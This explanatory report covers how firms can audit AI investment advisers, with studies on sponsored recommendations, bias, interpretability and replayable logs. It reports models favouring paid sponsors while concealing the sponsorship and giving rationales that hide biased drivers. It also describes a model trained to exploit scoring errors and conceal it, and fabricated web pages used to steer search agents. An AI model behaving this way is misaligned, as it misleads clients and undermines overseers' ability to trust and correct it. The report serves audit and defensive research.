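The name swap works best with invented names. Models are trained on a lot of text about famous funds, so attaching a famous fund's name to different charges can contradict that text. The same swap can test whether the names on research reports and news articles influence the advice. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan et al., 2026) found that models' preferences for certain sources can outweigh what the sources contain, and that these preferences persist when the prompt tells the models to avoid them.

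### Sponsored recommendations under hidden instructions

A firm can introduce a commercial influence with one sentence in the assistant's hidden instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 23 models acting as flight-booking assistants. The instructions suggested, but did not require, prioritising certain airlines that paid commission. The customer then asked for help choosing between a sponsored flight and a similar unsponsored one at about half the price.

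Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the customer asked to book an unsponsored flight, and the researchers recorded how often the assistant brought up a sponsored alternative and, when it did, whether it disclosed the sponsorship.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Concealed the sponsorship when it raised a sponsored alternative |
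|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Of these four, Claude recommended the sponsored flight least often and was also the least likely to disclose the sponsorship. A firm therefore has to measure influence and disclosure separately. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so someone who checked only the facts would have approved all these answers.

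Commercial influence can also vary with client traits. The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers whose messages suggested a privileged background and to 48.6% of those who seemed disadvantaged. A firm that tests for commercial influence with only one type of client could underestimate it for others.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. The researchers also told the models to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest, and then had a user describe financial distress. The OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. In the original study, the newer GPT-5.1 recommended predatory loans 71% of the time.

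An auditor can test for commercial influence by removing the instruction to favour the sponsor and running the same clients again. The difference between the two sets of recommendations measures the instruction's effect. Changing only the size of the commission is a weaker test because it could miss this influence. When Maier and colleagues raised the commission from 1% to 20%, GPT-3.5's rate of sponsored recommendations changed by at most 7 points, even though the model often followed the instruction to favour the sponsor. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed the rate by about 80 points.

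Telling a model to serve the client does not reliably solve the problem. Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, but GPT-5.1 still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Other models improved, but many still did not fully put the customer first.

A request from the customer worked much better. Maier and colleagues had the customer ask for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, which cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open models and from 53% to zero in the OpenAI ones. The paper's title credits the table, but telling a model to pick the cheapest option probably caused much of the drop. The cheapest fund may not suit an investor, so they can't copy this request directly, but asking for a table of charges and risks would at least let them see the comparison.

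The exact rates in both studies depend on which language model scored the answers. On the same 1,000 replies, three scoring models put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. Scoring the rationale alone also avoids an error in an early version of the replication, which let the scoring model read the assistant's private reasoning. The scoring model counted the sponsorship as disclosed because the word "sponsoring" appeared there, and the concealment rate came out at 3%.

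An auditor can make the test stricter for investment advice by adding a fund that no client should want. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model plays a financial adviser who is paid by commission and chooses from a private menu. In each round, one product pays the highest commission but has the lowest expected return and the highest volatility. No fact about the client could justify choosing it, so the auditor doesn't have to argue about suitability. The model was told to maximise commission, so the results don't show how often an ordinary adviser gives bad advice, but a firm can add the same kind of fund to its own menu during a test.

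A firm probably can't rely on its clients to notice this influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an ebook using a search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with search, which is close to chance, and 61.2% of the time with an assistant that promoted them. Most didn't notice the promotion, and a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference. Investors might be more careful, since investing savings is much more serious than choosing a free book.

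### Web pages written to win a recommendation

The commercial interest may belong to an outside company, which can publish pages praising its own product in the hope that an AI adviser that searches the web will repeat them. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about finance, health, law and consumer technology in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*. They ran each question with ordinary search results and with six kinds of manipulation, in which fabricated pages replaced the first result or the first three.

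Models recommended the planted product at rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Text hidden in a page's code almost never worked. A single page made to look like it came from an authoritative institution succeeded 14.2% of the time on average. Sets of three pages succeeded 24.8% of the time when they seemed to agree independently and 37.2% of the time when they cited one another. Adding distinct sources raised the success rate, but repeating the same source did not.

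These rates apply only when the attacker has already got the pages into the top results, so the risk in ordinary use is lower. Only a quarter of the questions were about finance. But a client who reads "several independent sources recommend this fund" has no way of knowing that one company wrote all of them.

The auditor can test whether retrieved pages influence the advice by replacing them while keeping the client and the question the same. If replacing a promotional page with a neutral one changes the recommendation, the promotional page influenced it. When several pages support the same product, the auditor should also replace them together. Restricting the adviser to the bank's own research, as OCBC does, excludes outside pages, but the bank's research may favour the bank's products.

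### Matching the test to the driver

| Suspected driver | What the auditor changes | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A stated trait, such as gender | The label, including a version with none | Traits that the client's name or wording suggests |
| An implied trait | The name or dialect, with the same financial facts | Cues that the auditor didn't include |
| A brand | The names of two products, with their charges and risks left in place | A menu that contains only the firm's products |
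| A hidden commercial instruction | The instruction, by removing it | Preferences from the model's training |
| A retrieved page | The page, then all pages that support the same product | Bias that every available source shares |
| The design of the portfolios | The firm's revenue, by rebuilding the portfolios as if each earned the same | Nothing in the model's behaviour may reveal it, so the auditor needs the firm's records |

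Once a test finds a driver, the auditor counts how many of the affected clients received a rationale that mentioned it.

### When does a commercial interest become a fault?

A firm can earn more from a product that is also the best one for the client. This is still a conflict of interest, because the firm would have a reason to recommend the product even if it didn't suit the client. Testing shows whether the firm's interest changes the advice and what the change costs.

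Suppose two funds have the same holdings, risk and charges, and the adviser always picks the one that pays the firm more. The client loses nothing, and disclosure may be enough. But if the firm's fund costs 0.5% more a year, a client with $200,000 pays an extra $1,000 in the first year for no benefit. Disclosing the conflict doesn't make that good advice, and the evidence on "Sponsored" labels suggests many clients wouldn't act on the disclosure. The firm should remove the instruction or the fund.

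Failing to disclose an influence can itself be a fault. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2015 policy, which *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) quotes, treats unidentified advertising as deceptive if it misleads consumers into believing it is independent or impartial. An adviser that picked a fund because of a sponsorship deal could mislead a client in this way by saying "this fund suits your cautious approach", even if the fund does suit a cautious client.

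## Can the model's internal computation be inspected directly?

All the tests so far change the adviser's inputs and measure its outputs. This is the best way to find out whether the example client's cautious risk answer drives the recommendation.

These tests reveal less about how the client's answer affects the recommendation. The model may represent a cautious answer as a dislike of losses, which is what the firm wanted to know. Or it may treat the answer as a sign that the client knows little about investing, and recommend fewer shares for that reason. Testing the model with a profile of an experienced investor who dislikes losses could distinguish the two, but auditors don't think of every such profile. The model could also behave badly only in situations that no test profile covers.

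Inspecting the model's internal computation may help with both problems, but it requires access to the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. For each token, the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer updates in turn. An auditor with access can save these numbers, copy them from one run to another, or change them partway through a run.

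### Probes show what information is present

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a fact about the prompt from the activations. To build one for the risk answer, the auditor runs 1,000 invented clients through the model, half with the cautious answer and half with the neutral one. The auditor saves the activations at one layer, just before the model writes its figure, and fits a formula to most of the clients:

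score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Each *h* is one of the saved numbers, each *w* is its weight in the probe, and *b* is a constant. A positive score means the probe predicts a cautious client. The auditor then checks the probe's predictions on the clients left out of the fitting.

If the probe is right 98% of the time, information about the risk answer is present at that layer, which is unsurprising because the answer was in the prompt. A similar probe could probably recover the client's home town. Neither result would show that the model used the information to arrive at 28%.

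Probes are more useful for facts that the client never stated. An auditor could train one on messages from men and women to see whether the model infers the writer's gender. The probe might only be detecting words such as "grocery" and "portfolio", so the auditor should test it on messages matched for vocabulary. Even if the probe passes, the auditor has to intervene in the computation to find out whether the inference affected the advice.

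### Activation patching shows what the model uses

*Activation patching* applies the idea of a counterfactual pair to the inside of the model. For the risk answer, it takes four steps:

1. Run the client with the cautious answer and record the recommendation, 28%.
2. Run the same client with the neutral answer, record 45%, and save the activations.
3. Run the cautious version again, but replace the activations at one layer and one place in the text with those saved from the neutral run.
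4. Record the new figure, then repeat for other layers and places.

If one replacement raises the figure from 28% to 42%, the activations at that point carry most of the risk answer's effect:

(42 − 28) / (45 − 28) = 0.82

Access to the model also lets the auditor measure effects too small to change the figure the model writes. Before writing the figure, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Suppose it gives "30" a probability of 0.6 and "25" a probability of 0.4, for an average of 28%. If a patch moves the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the average rises to 28.5%, but a model that always writes the most likely figure would recommend 30% before and after the patch.

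The two prompts have to line up word for word, or the auditor will copy activations into the wrong place. A small effect at every point doesn't prove that the answer is irrelevant, because the model may carry the same information by two routes, so that blocking one doesn't change the recommendation.

### Sparse autoencoders and steering

Patching locates the effect but doesn't identify the concept involved. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that is meant to separate the activations into recognisable concepts. It converts the several thousand numbers in the residual stream into a much longer list of *features*, nearly all of them zero for any given text, then reconstructs the original numbers from that list. These features are internal to the model, unlike the client details in a feature-level audit. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

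An auditor could look for features that become active when the example client gives the cautious answer. Suppose one seems to represent caution and another inexperience. *Steering* changes the strength of a feature during a run:

new activations = old activations + α × d

Here *d* is the feature's direction in the residual stream and *α* is the size of the change. If removing the caution feature raises the recommendation from 28% to 38%, and removing the inexperience feature raises it to 33%, the model was partly treating a cautious client as a novice. The auditor has to remove the activation that was present in the original run, because turning a feature up to an extreme strength shows only that it can affect the advice, and most concepts related to money probably can.

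Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) applied this method to finance in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*. They used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, with a ready-made sparse autoencoder of 131,072 features. They had a language model write texts about 46 economic topics and kept the 7,278 features that responded most strongly and selectively to those topics.

In one experiment, the model chose between an S&P 500 index fund and US government bonds. Strengthening its risk-aversion feature made it gradually more likely to choose the bonds. Telling it to be "10%" or "20%" more risk-averse made that probability jump, and such instructions also produced jumps in GPT-5.5.

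The instruction increased risk aversion the most, but it also changed other concepts, the largest by about half as much. In a second experiment, the model chose between two equally risky projects worth $12 million and $7 million. Risk aversion shouldn't affect this choice, and steering the feature never stopped the model from correctly choosing the $12 million project. But a strong enough instruction to be risk-averse made it choose the $7 million project.

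In the feature-level audits described earlier, changing "neutral" to "cautious" on the intake form changes one fact about the client but may change several internal drivers. The audit still correctly measures the total effect of changing the client's answer, but it can't attribute that effect to the client's attitude to risk alone.

### Comparing the stated reasons with the internal ones

Chen and colleagues also compared the model's stated reasons with its computation. They gave the model Wall Street Journal articles and asked whether each would raise or lower 14 economic quantities, such as employment. They calculated each feature's contribution by multiplying its activation by the *gradient*, which measures how much a small change in that feature would shift the answer. They also asked the model to divide 100 points among the topics it considered relevant.

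The paper's abstract describes a "stark disconnect" between the two, but the results are more mixed. Some forecasts showed substantial agreement, while for four forecasts, including the one for the interest rate on three-month government debt, the correlation across topics was not statistically significant. The model gave its points in response to a different prompt from the one the researchers analysed, so it may not have been describing quite the same computation. The comparison also used averages over many cases, so it provides little evidence about the explanation of any one answer.

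In one small example, the interest-rate forecast, the model's explanation did match the cause of its prediction. When told about a housing crisis, the model wrongly predicted that the rate would rise, and explained that investors would rush to safe assets. When the researchers strengthened a feature associated with central-bank stimulus, the model predicted a fall and explained that central banks cut rates in a crisis.

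### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

The best evidence that this kind of work could help with a driver the model doesn't mention comes from hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on deciding which candidates to interview. The prompts warned against bias, and in simple tests the models showed very little. Adding realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, made interview rates differ by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications that didn't reveal the bias.

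The researchers then edited the activations of the open models:

- They ran texts about people of different races and genders through the model and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two averages, adjusted for how much each number normally varies, gave a direction for race or gender.
- They calculated the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
- While the model judged a real CV, they moved its activations to the midpoint, so that neither group's value remained.

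The gaps usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%. The side effects were small. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two of the models and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma 3 models.

This experiment goes further than a probe because the researchers removed the information and the decisions changed. They also tested candidates whose race was implied only by an alumni group, comparing historically Black colleges such as Morehouse with mostly White ones such as Emory. Removing the race direction still reduced the gap. A college can also suggest prestige or region, but the direction came from a separate set of invented texts, so the result is good evidence that the models were inferring race and using it.

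A firm could run the same experiment on requests for investment advice. If the model recommends a lower shareholding in response to a woman's message than to a man's with the same finances, and removing the gender direction closes the gap, the model was probably using her gender. The label tests on GPT-5.2 could not distinguish between a model using gender and a model responding to what women write.

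### Searching for an objective that nobody disclosed

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder case than looking for an obvious factor such as race or gender, because the investigators did not know what the model's objective was. The researchers had trained the model to exploit known errors in the automated scoring used to train it, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated it found the objective, and the team that failed could only send prompts and read the answers.

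The result supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of inspecting the model's internal computation, because the successful teams also had the training data and found important clues by searching it. The objective was also planted, which may have made it easier to find.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for Anthropic, makes this kind of search more practical. It compares individual *neurons*, the model's small computing units, before and after further training, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the training had added. A bank that trains an open model on its own sales material would have both versions, so it could use the same comparison to look for a learned preference for its own funds.

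Shone and Dunlap also found that most methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An AI adviser trained to ignore gender may therefore still infer it.

### How understandable are single neurons?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Several results from 2026 challenge that view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as compactly as sparse autoencoder features do. If so, an auditor may not need a sparse autoencoder.

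In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, examined the open model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

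Much of the change comes from better tools. In 2023, Cammarata's team could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons from the same model.

A month later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. But Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so an auditor who switches off one "caution" neuron and still gets 28% can't conclude that caution didn't affect the result.

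Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that the essay doesn't change the overall picture. He also objects that a neuron with a clear meaning may do something different in combination with others. This objection is more serious for financial advice, because a recommended shareholding depends on many neurons acting together, and labelling each one doesn't explain how the model combines caution, age and debt to reach 28%.

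In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a shift in the focus of Anthropic's interpretability team, from fully understanding models to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. One reason for the shift is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### The answer can depend on the method

Two competent auditors could inspect the same model and disagree. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapping the features of one model got different results. Features with precise labels also turned out to be vague. One that supposedly meant "God" could respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God.

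Attitude to risk has the same problem. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) derived three directions for risk in Gemma 2 9B, the model that Chen and colleagues used. One came from the difference between activations for risky and safe words, and the other two came from the model's choices between gambles. Removing one of these directions from the example client's run might not give the same figure as removing another. The feature that Chen and colleagues used for risk aversion also had a broader label in a public database, "avoidance and caution in various contexts".

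Auditors can reduce this problem by choosing the layer, the direction and the size of the change before they see any results. They should also remove a few random directions of the same size. If removing a random direction changes the 28% as much as removing "caution" does, the "caution" label means very little.

### Which firms can look inside

Most firms rent their model and never see its activations, so they can't use any of these methods. Karvonen and Marks had the same problem with GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They could measure the bias in these models, but only the developers could have edited the activations.

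A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has full access to the model's internal computation. It may not have to train a sparse autoencoder, because Neuronpedia, a public database, lists ready-made ones for models including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The firm would still need the right autoencoder for its exact model and staff who know how to use it.

Findings from inspecting an open model don't carry over to a rented one, since models can respond to the same client detail in opposite ways, as Claude and GPT 5.5 did to a client saving for education. At most, an explanation of how Gemma represents caution could help an auditor choose what to test in GPT. The inspection procedure does carry over, since Karvonen and Marks used the same one on several open models, but they had to calculate new directions for each.

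The open model that an auditor inspects must also be the one that advises clients. If a bank's AI adviser combines Llama with retrieved research, a product menu and an output filter, the auditor should inspect Llama with the research and menu in its prompt, and test the filter separately.

### Could a provider or an outside assessor do the work?

A provider could inspect its model for a bank without handing over the weights. The bank would send its instructions, its menu and perhaps 200 counterfactual pairs of invented clients. The provider would run the pairs with and without the gender direction removed, and return both sets of recommendations. The bank could compare these results with its own tests, but it would have to trust the provider's choice of direction, and the provider would be assessing its own product.

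An outside assessor would be more independent, and there is some precedent for outside firms working on deployed systems. Goodfire lists a 2025 project with the Japanese internet company Rakuten that used sparse autoencoders to detect personal information. But an outside assessor needs the provider's permission to work on a closed model.

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let staff from four organisations examine its models and safety work as "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access to internal resources such as model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the assessment. The limits in the table come from several accounts, including thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

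| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
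| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |

None of this work covers financial advice. Goodfire's assessment is the closest in method, but it concerns how OpenAI trains its models, and no assessor will examine how a model behaves with a particular bank's instructions and menu. A bank that rents a model from OpenAI therefore can't cite these agreements as evidence that anyone has checked the reasons behind its AI adviser's recommendations.

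The terms would also be too restrictive for a bank that wanted an independent opinion. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

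OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The main financial rules also don't specify which internal method an auditor should use, how large an effect must be to count, or how much of the computation an explanation has to cover, so a firm that commissions an inspection has to settle these points in the contract. If the model is open, the firm can first test the assessor by secretly training a copy to favour one fund and checking whether the assessor finds the preference.

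## What should be logged, and what can a log prove?

Suppose the example client complains in 2028 that 28% in shares was too cautious. By then the firm may have changed its instructions, research and model, so testing the current adviser would reveal little about the advice given in 2026. The firm needs a record complete enough to *replay* the case, which means running it again, either unchanged or with one element altered.

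### What one record needs

A saved chat contains what the client typed and read, but it leaves out most of what the model received. The table shows a fuller record for the example client, with invented entries.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Client's own words | "I'd rather not lose much", "I finish work in four years" |
| Client facts as sent to the model | Age 61, savings $200,000, risk answer cautious, retires 2030 |
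| Instructions | Full text of version 14 |
| Retrieved documents | Market outlook of 1 December 2026, with the three paragraphs that the model received |
| Tool calls | Balance request for the client's account, result $200,000 |
| Product menu | Every fund, in the order the model received them |
| Model and settings | Exact model version, medium reasoning effort |
| Raw output | "28% in shares, because you retire in four years" |
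| Filters | Added a risk warning, left the figure alone |
| Human edits | None |
| Text the client received | The raw output with the risk warning |

With separate entries for each stage, an auditor can see whether the interview summary, a filter or an employee changed something.

The log should hold the prompt's full text, since a name or reference number may stop working. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026. A firm that had logged only a prompt's reference number might then be unable to recover the text.

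The same applies to research documents. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, recorded the version of each document collection and the passages used, so that a replay would still work after the documents changed. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), without such a record one can only guess which retrieved item caused an agent's behaviour.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log more, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. Logging software can record that the model received a paragraph about falling share prices, but an auditor has to test whether the paragraph influenced the 28%.

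The entries also have to be linked. In *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a language model searched the records of 44 runs of a system that develops trading strategies. When the records were linked and organised by stage, the model found all the evidence requested, and all 44 runs could be replayed. When the same files were in no particular order, it found 43.2% of the evidence, and none could be replayed.

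A tidy log can still be wrong. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, found several faults in the logs of earlier experiments. The logs recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the software never sent that setting. When the software couldn't find a decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default, which the logs didn't distinguish from a real decision. A firm should therefore log each request as it was sent and mark any value its own software supplied.

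### Turning a log into evidence of a driver

The example record proves that the model received the retirement date and the cautious answer, and that it gave the date as its reason, but not that either one affected the figure.

To find out, the auditor replays the case:

1. Run it unchanged ten times and check that the figures centre on 28%. These runs also give the noise floor.
2. Change the retirement date from 2030 to 2040, leave everything else alone, and run it ten more times.
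3. Restore the date, change the cautious answer to a neutral one, and run it ten more times.

If the averages are 28%, 30% and 45%, as in the earlier feature-level audit, the replay confirms that the rationale left out the main driver. If the unchanged runs average 35% instead, the log is probably missing something important, or part of the system has changed. The auditor would have to find the cause before testing any client details.

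A replay measures how the adviser responds to this case, but the original 28% came from a single run. If the adviser's answers vary, no number of replays can establish exactly what happened in that run.

The auditor also has to decide what to run again and what to take from the log.

| What runs again | What comes from the log | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and other ordinary code | The model's original answer | Whether the code handled that answer correctly |
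| The model and the code | Documents and tool results | Which facts, instructions or documents drive the recommendation |
| The whole system, with live data | Only the client's details | What the same client would receive today |

Only the second kind of replay can identify a driver, but it may require data that the log doesn't contain. For example, if the auditor changes the retirement date, the model may request a bond price that it didn't request the first time. Khatchadourian recommends deciding in advance how to handle such requests. The auditor could stop the run, or fetch the price and mark it as new.

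A model's saved replies are not always enough to replay an agent's run. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, tested a system that replays agents using these replies. The system made no new model calls in any of the ten test scenarios, but only two of the ten runs that used tools finished, because it couldn't yet supply saved tool results.

Comparing only the final recommendations can also hide a change in how the adviser reached them. Khatchadourian gave Claude Sonnet 4 invented problems with financial data and ran each one three times. The model made the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools in only 26%. In one case, a trade had a negative price. The model decided to quarantine the record in all three runs, but called the tool for escalating the problem to a human in only one. An investment adviser might similarly recommend 28% in two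 runs but check the client's debts in only one of them.

### Why the same input can give different answers

Most language models choose each token partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, yet replays often still differ.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can affect the order of the additions. The effect is usually too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks higher. Everything the model writes afterwards may then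 differ.

Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 continued "Queens, New York" and eight continued "New York City". After the researchers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds without the fix.

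Earlier requests can also affect the answer. Servers often save calculations from the start of one prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on multi-step tasks with tools, sending one request at a time so that batching couldn't affect the results. With reuse off, repeated runs produced identical tokens in all ten configurations. With reuse on, a small Qwen model's output differed from its output without reuse in 37.4% of tasks, and in 82.5% when the model's weights were stored less precisely to save memory. A follow-up on school mathematics found no detectable change in overall accuracy, though some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

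Even a complete log of the request may therefore not determine the answer. A firm can control batching and reuse if it runs its own model, though this makes the model somewhat slower. Firms that rent a model usually don't have that control, and may not be able to set the temperature either. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the October 2026 version of its interface rejects any request that includes a temperature.

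Khatchadourian and Franco suggest choosing models by how consistently they give the same output. At temperature zero, two small models gave identical output in all 16 runs of each financial task, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 12.5% of runs. They classed the small models as suitable for all regulated tasks and the large one as non-compliant. These classifications go too far, because they tested only five models and the main rules on advice don't require identical wording. Their test also checks only consistency, so a small model that always ignores the retirement date would pass.

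A driver test already allows for such variation by averaging repeated runs. But a few matching replays are weak evidence that an adviser is stable. Khatchadourian calculates that if an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, while eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time.

### When the model has gone or its reasoning is hidden

Firms often have to keep financial records for years, but the models they rent can be withdrawn much sooner. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, a year after the date in the model's name. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. Once a model is retired, ordinary requests to it fail. A US investment adviser that has to keep its communications for five years could therefore have a perfect record of the example client's case but be unable to rerun it on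 the same model.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It hopes to make old models available again, but that doesn't help a firm dealing with a complaint today. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

The firm could also run an open-weight model and keep a copy. If it rents a model instead, it could replay a sample of real cases with key details changed, and save the results, before the provider retires the model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for its public models, and OpenAI normally gives six months for its main ones. Replaying an old case on the replacement model would show only how the replacement responds.

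Providers also restrict access to the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the full reasoning text, although the survey of user controls described earlier listed it as available. Firms can get a summary written by a different model, but recent models omit it by default. Several of these models may refuse if asked to include their internal reasoning in the answer instead.

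Hidden reasoning can also be part of the input. In the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI by default feeds available reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation into later ones, but customers can't read it. If the hidden reasoning in the first turn described the example client as a novice, that could affect the 28% three turns later. The firm can exclude reasoning from earlier turns and log that setting. Or it can keep the encrypted reasoning that the provider returns and send it back during a replay on a compatible model, though the firm still can't read that reasoning.

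### Can anyone trust the record later?

A web page can change or disappear the day after the adviser reads it, so the log needs the text the model received as well as the address. It also needs the date and the position of each search result. For prices and account balances, it needs the values the model received and the date.

If the firm stores the log in an ordinary database, an administrator could also alter it without leaving a trace, for example by deleting the cautious answer. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of 11 tools for tracking AI agents and found that none offered cryptographic protection against this.

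A common protection is a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file. Changing one character almost certainly produces a different hash. The firm can sign the record's hash, have an outside service timestamp it, and add it to a list that allows new entries but no edits. Later, an auditor recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. NovaFabric detected all three kinds of tampering in its tests. Such protection need not slow the adviser noticeably. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action before it happened and making a tamper-evident record of it.

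A valid signature proves only that the record hasn't changed since someone signed it. Anyone who controls the signing key can sign a false record, and later checks won't show that it's false. Separating the staff who run the adviser from those who control the key makes this harder.

A complete log is also a serious privacy risk, because it contains the client's savings, debts and remarks about family. Some firms arrange for the provider to store nothing. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes an arrangement where data sent through the feature isn't stored after the response. The firm's own log may then be the only copy, so the firm has to decide who can read it and when to delete it.

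Deleting sensitive details can make a replay useless. If the firm removes a remark about a divorce, an auditor can no longer test whether the remark led the model to recommend fewer shares. Even replacing the client's name with a code can change the advice, since the model may have inferred gender from the name. It is better to give most staff a redacted copy, keep the original encrypted, and let a few people use it for replays. NovaFabric's redaction found all 14 types of passwords and access keys planted in its test, but recognising a sensitive remark in a client's message is much harder.

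### Moving steps into ordinary code

Many of these obstacles affect only the language model. Ordinary code that uses no random numbers and reads only its logged inputs can give the same result every time. If such code calculates the client's fees, an auditor can repeat the calculation years later without access to the model.

*Janus* (2026) uses this approach for AI agents that can make payments. The model proposes an action, and fixed rules allow or block it based only on recorded events. An auditor can then rederive each decision without rerunning the model.

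Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026) built a similar check for investment advice in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*. They compared advisers with a fixed program that ranks shares by a formula and turns the ranking into orders. Its orders depend only on the client's holdings, company data, the available cash and the version of the rules. Running the program twice on the same inputs gives orders that match character for character.

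They measured three things over repeated runs:

- *Validity* is the share of runs that break no constraint. An adviser can fail by spending more cash than the client has, recommending a share outside the allowed list or citing a fact that isn't in the case.
- *Stability* is the average overlap between the shares recommended in each pair of runs. The overlap is the number of shares in both recommendations divided by the number in either.
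- *Agreement* is the average proportion of the fixed program's chosen shares that the adviser also recommends.

In one example, a client has $900 to invest and the broker charges $2.50 for each $1,000, or part of $1,000, in an order. A single $900 order costs $2.50. Splitting it into two orders of $450 costs $5, because each order starts a new fee band:

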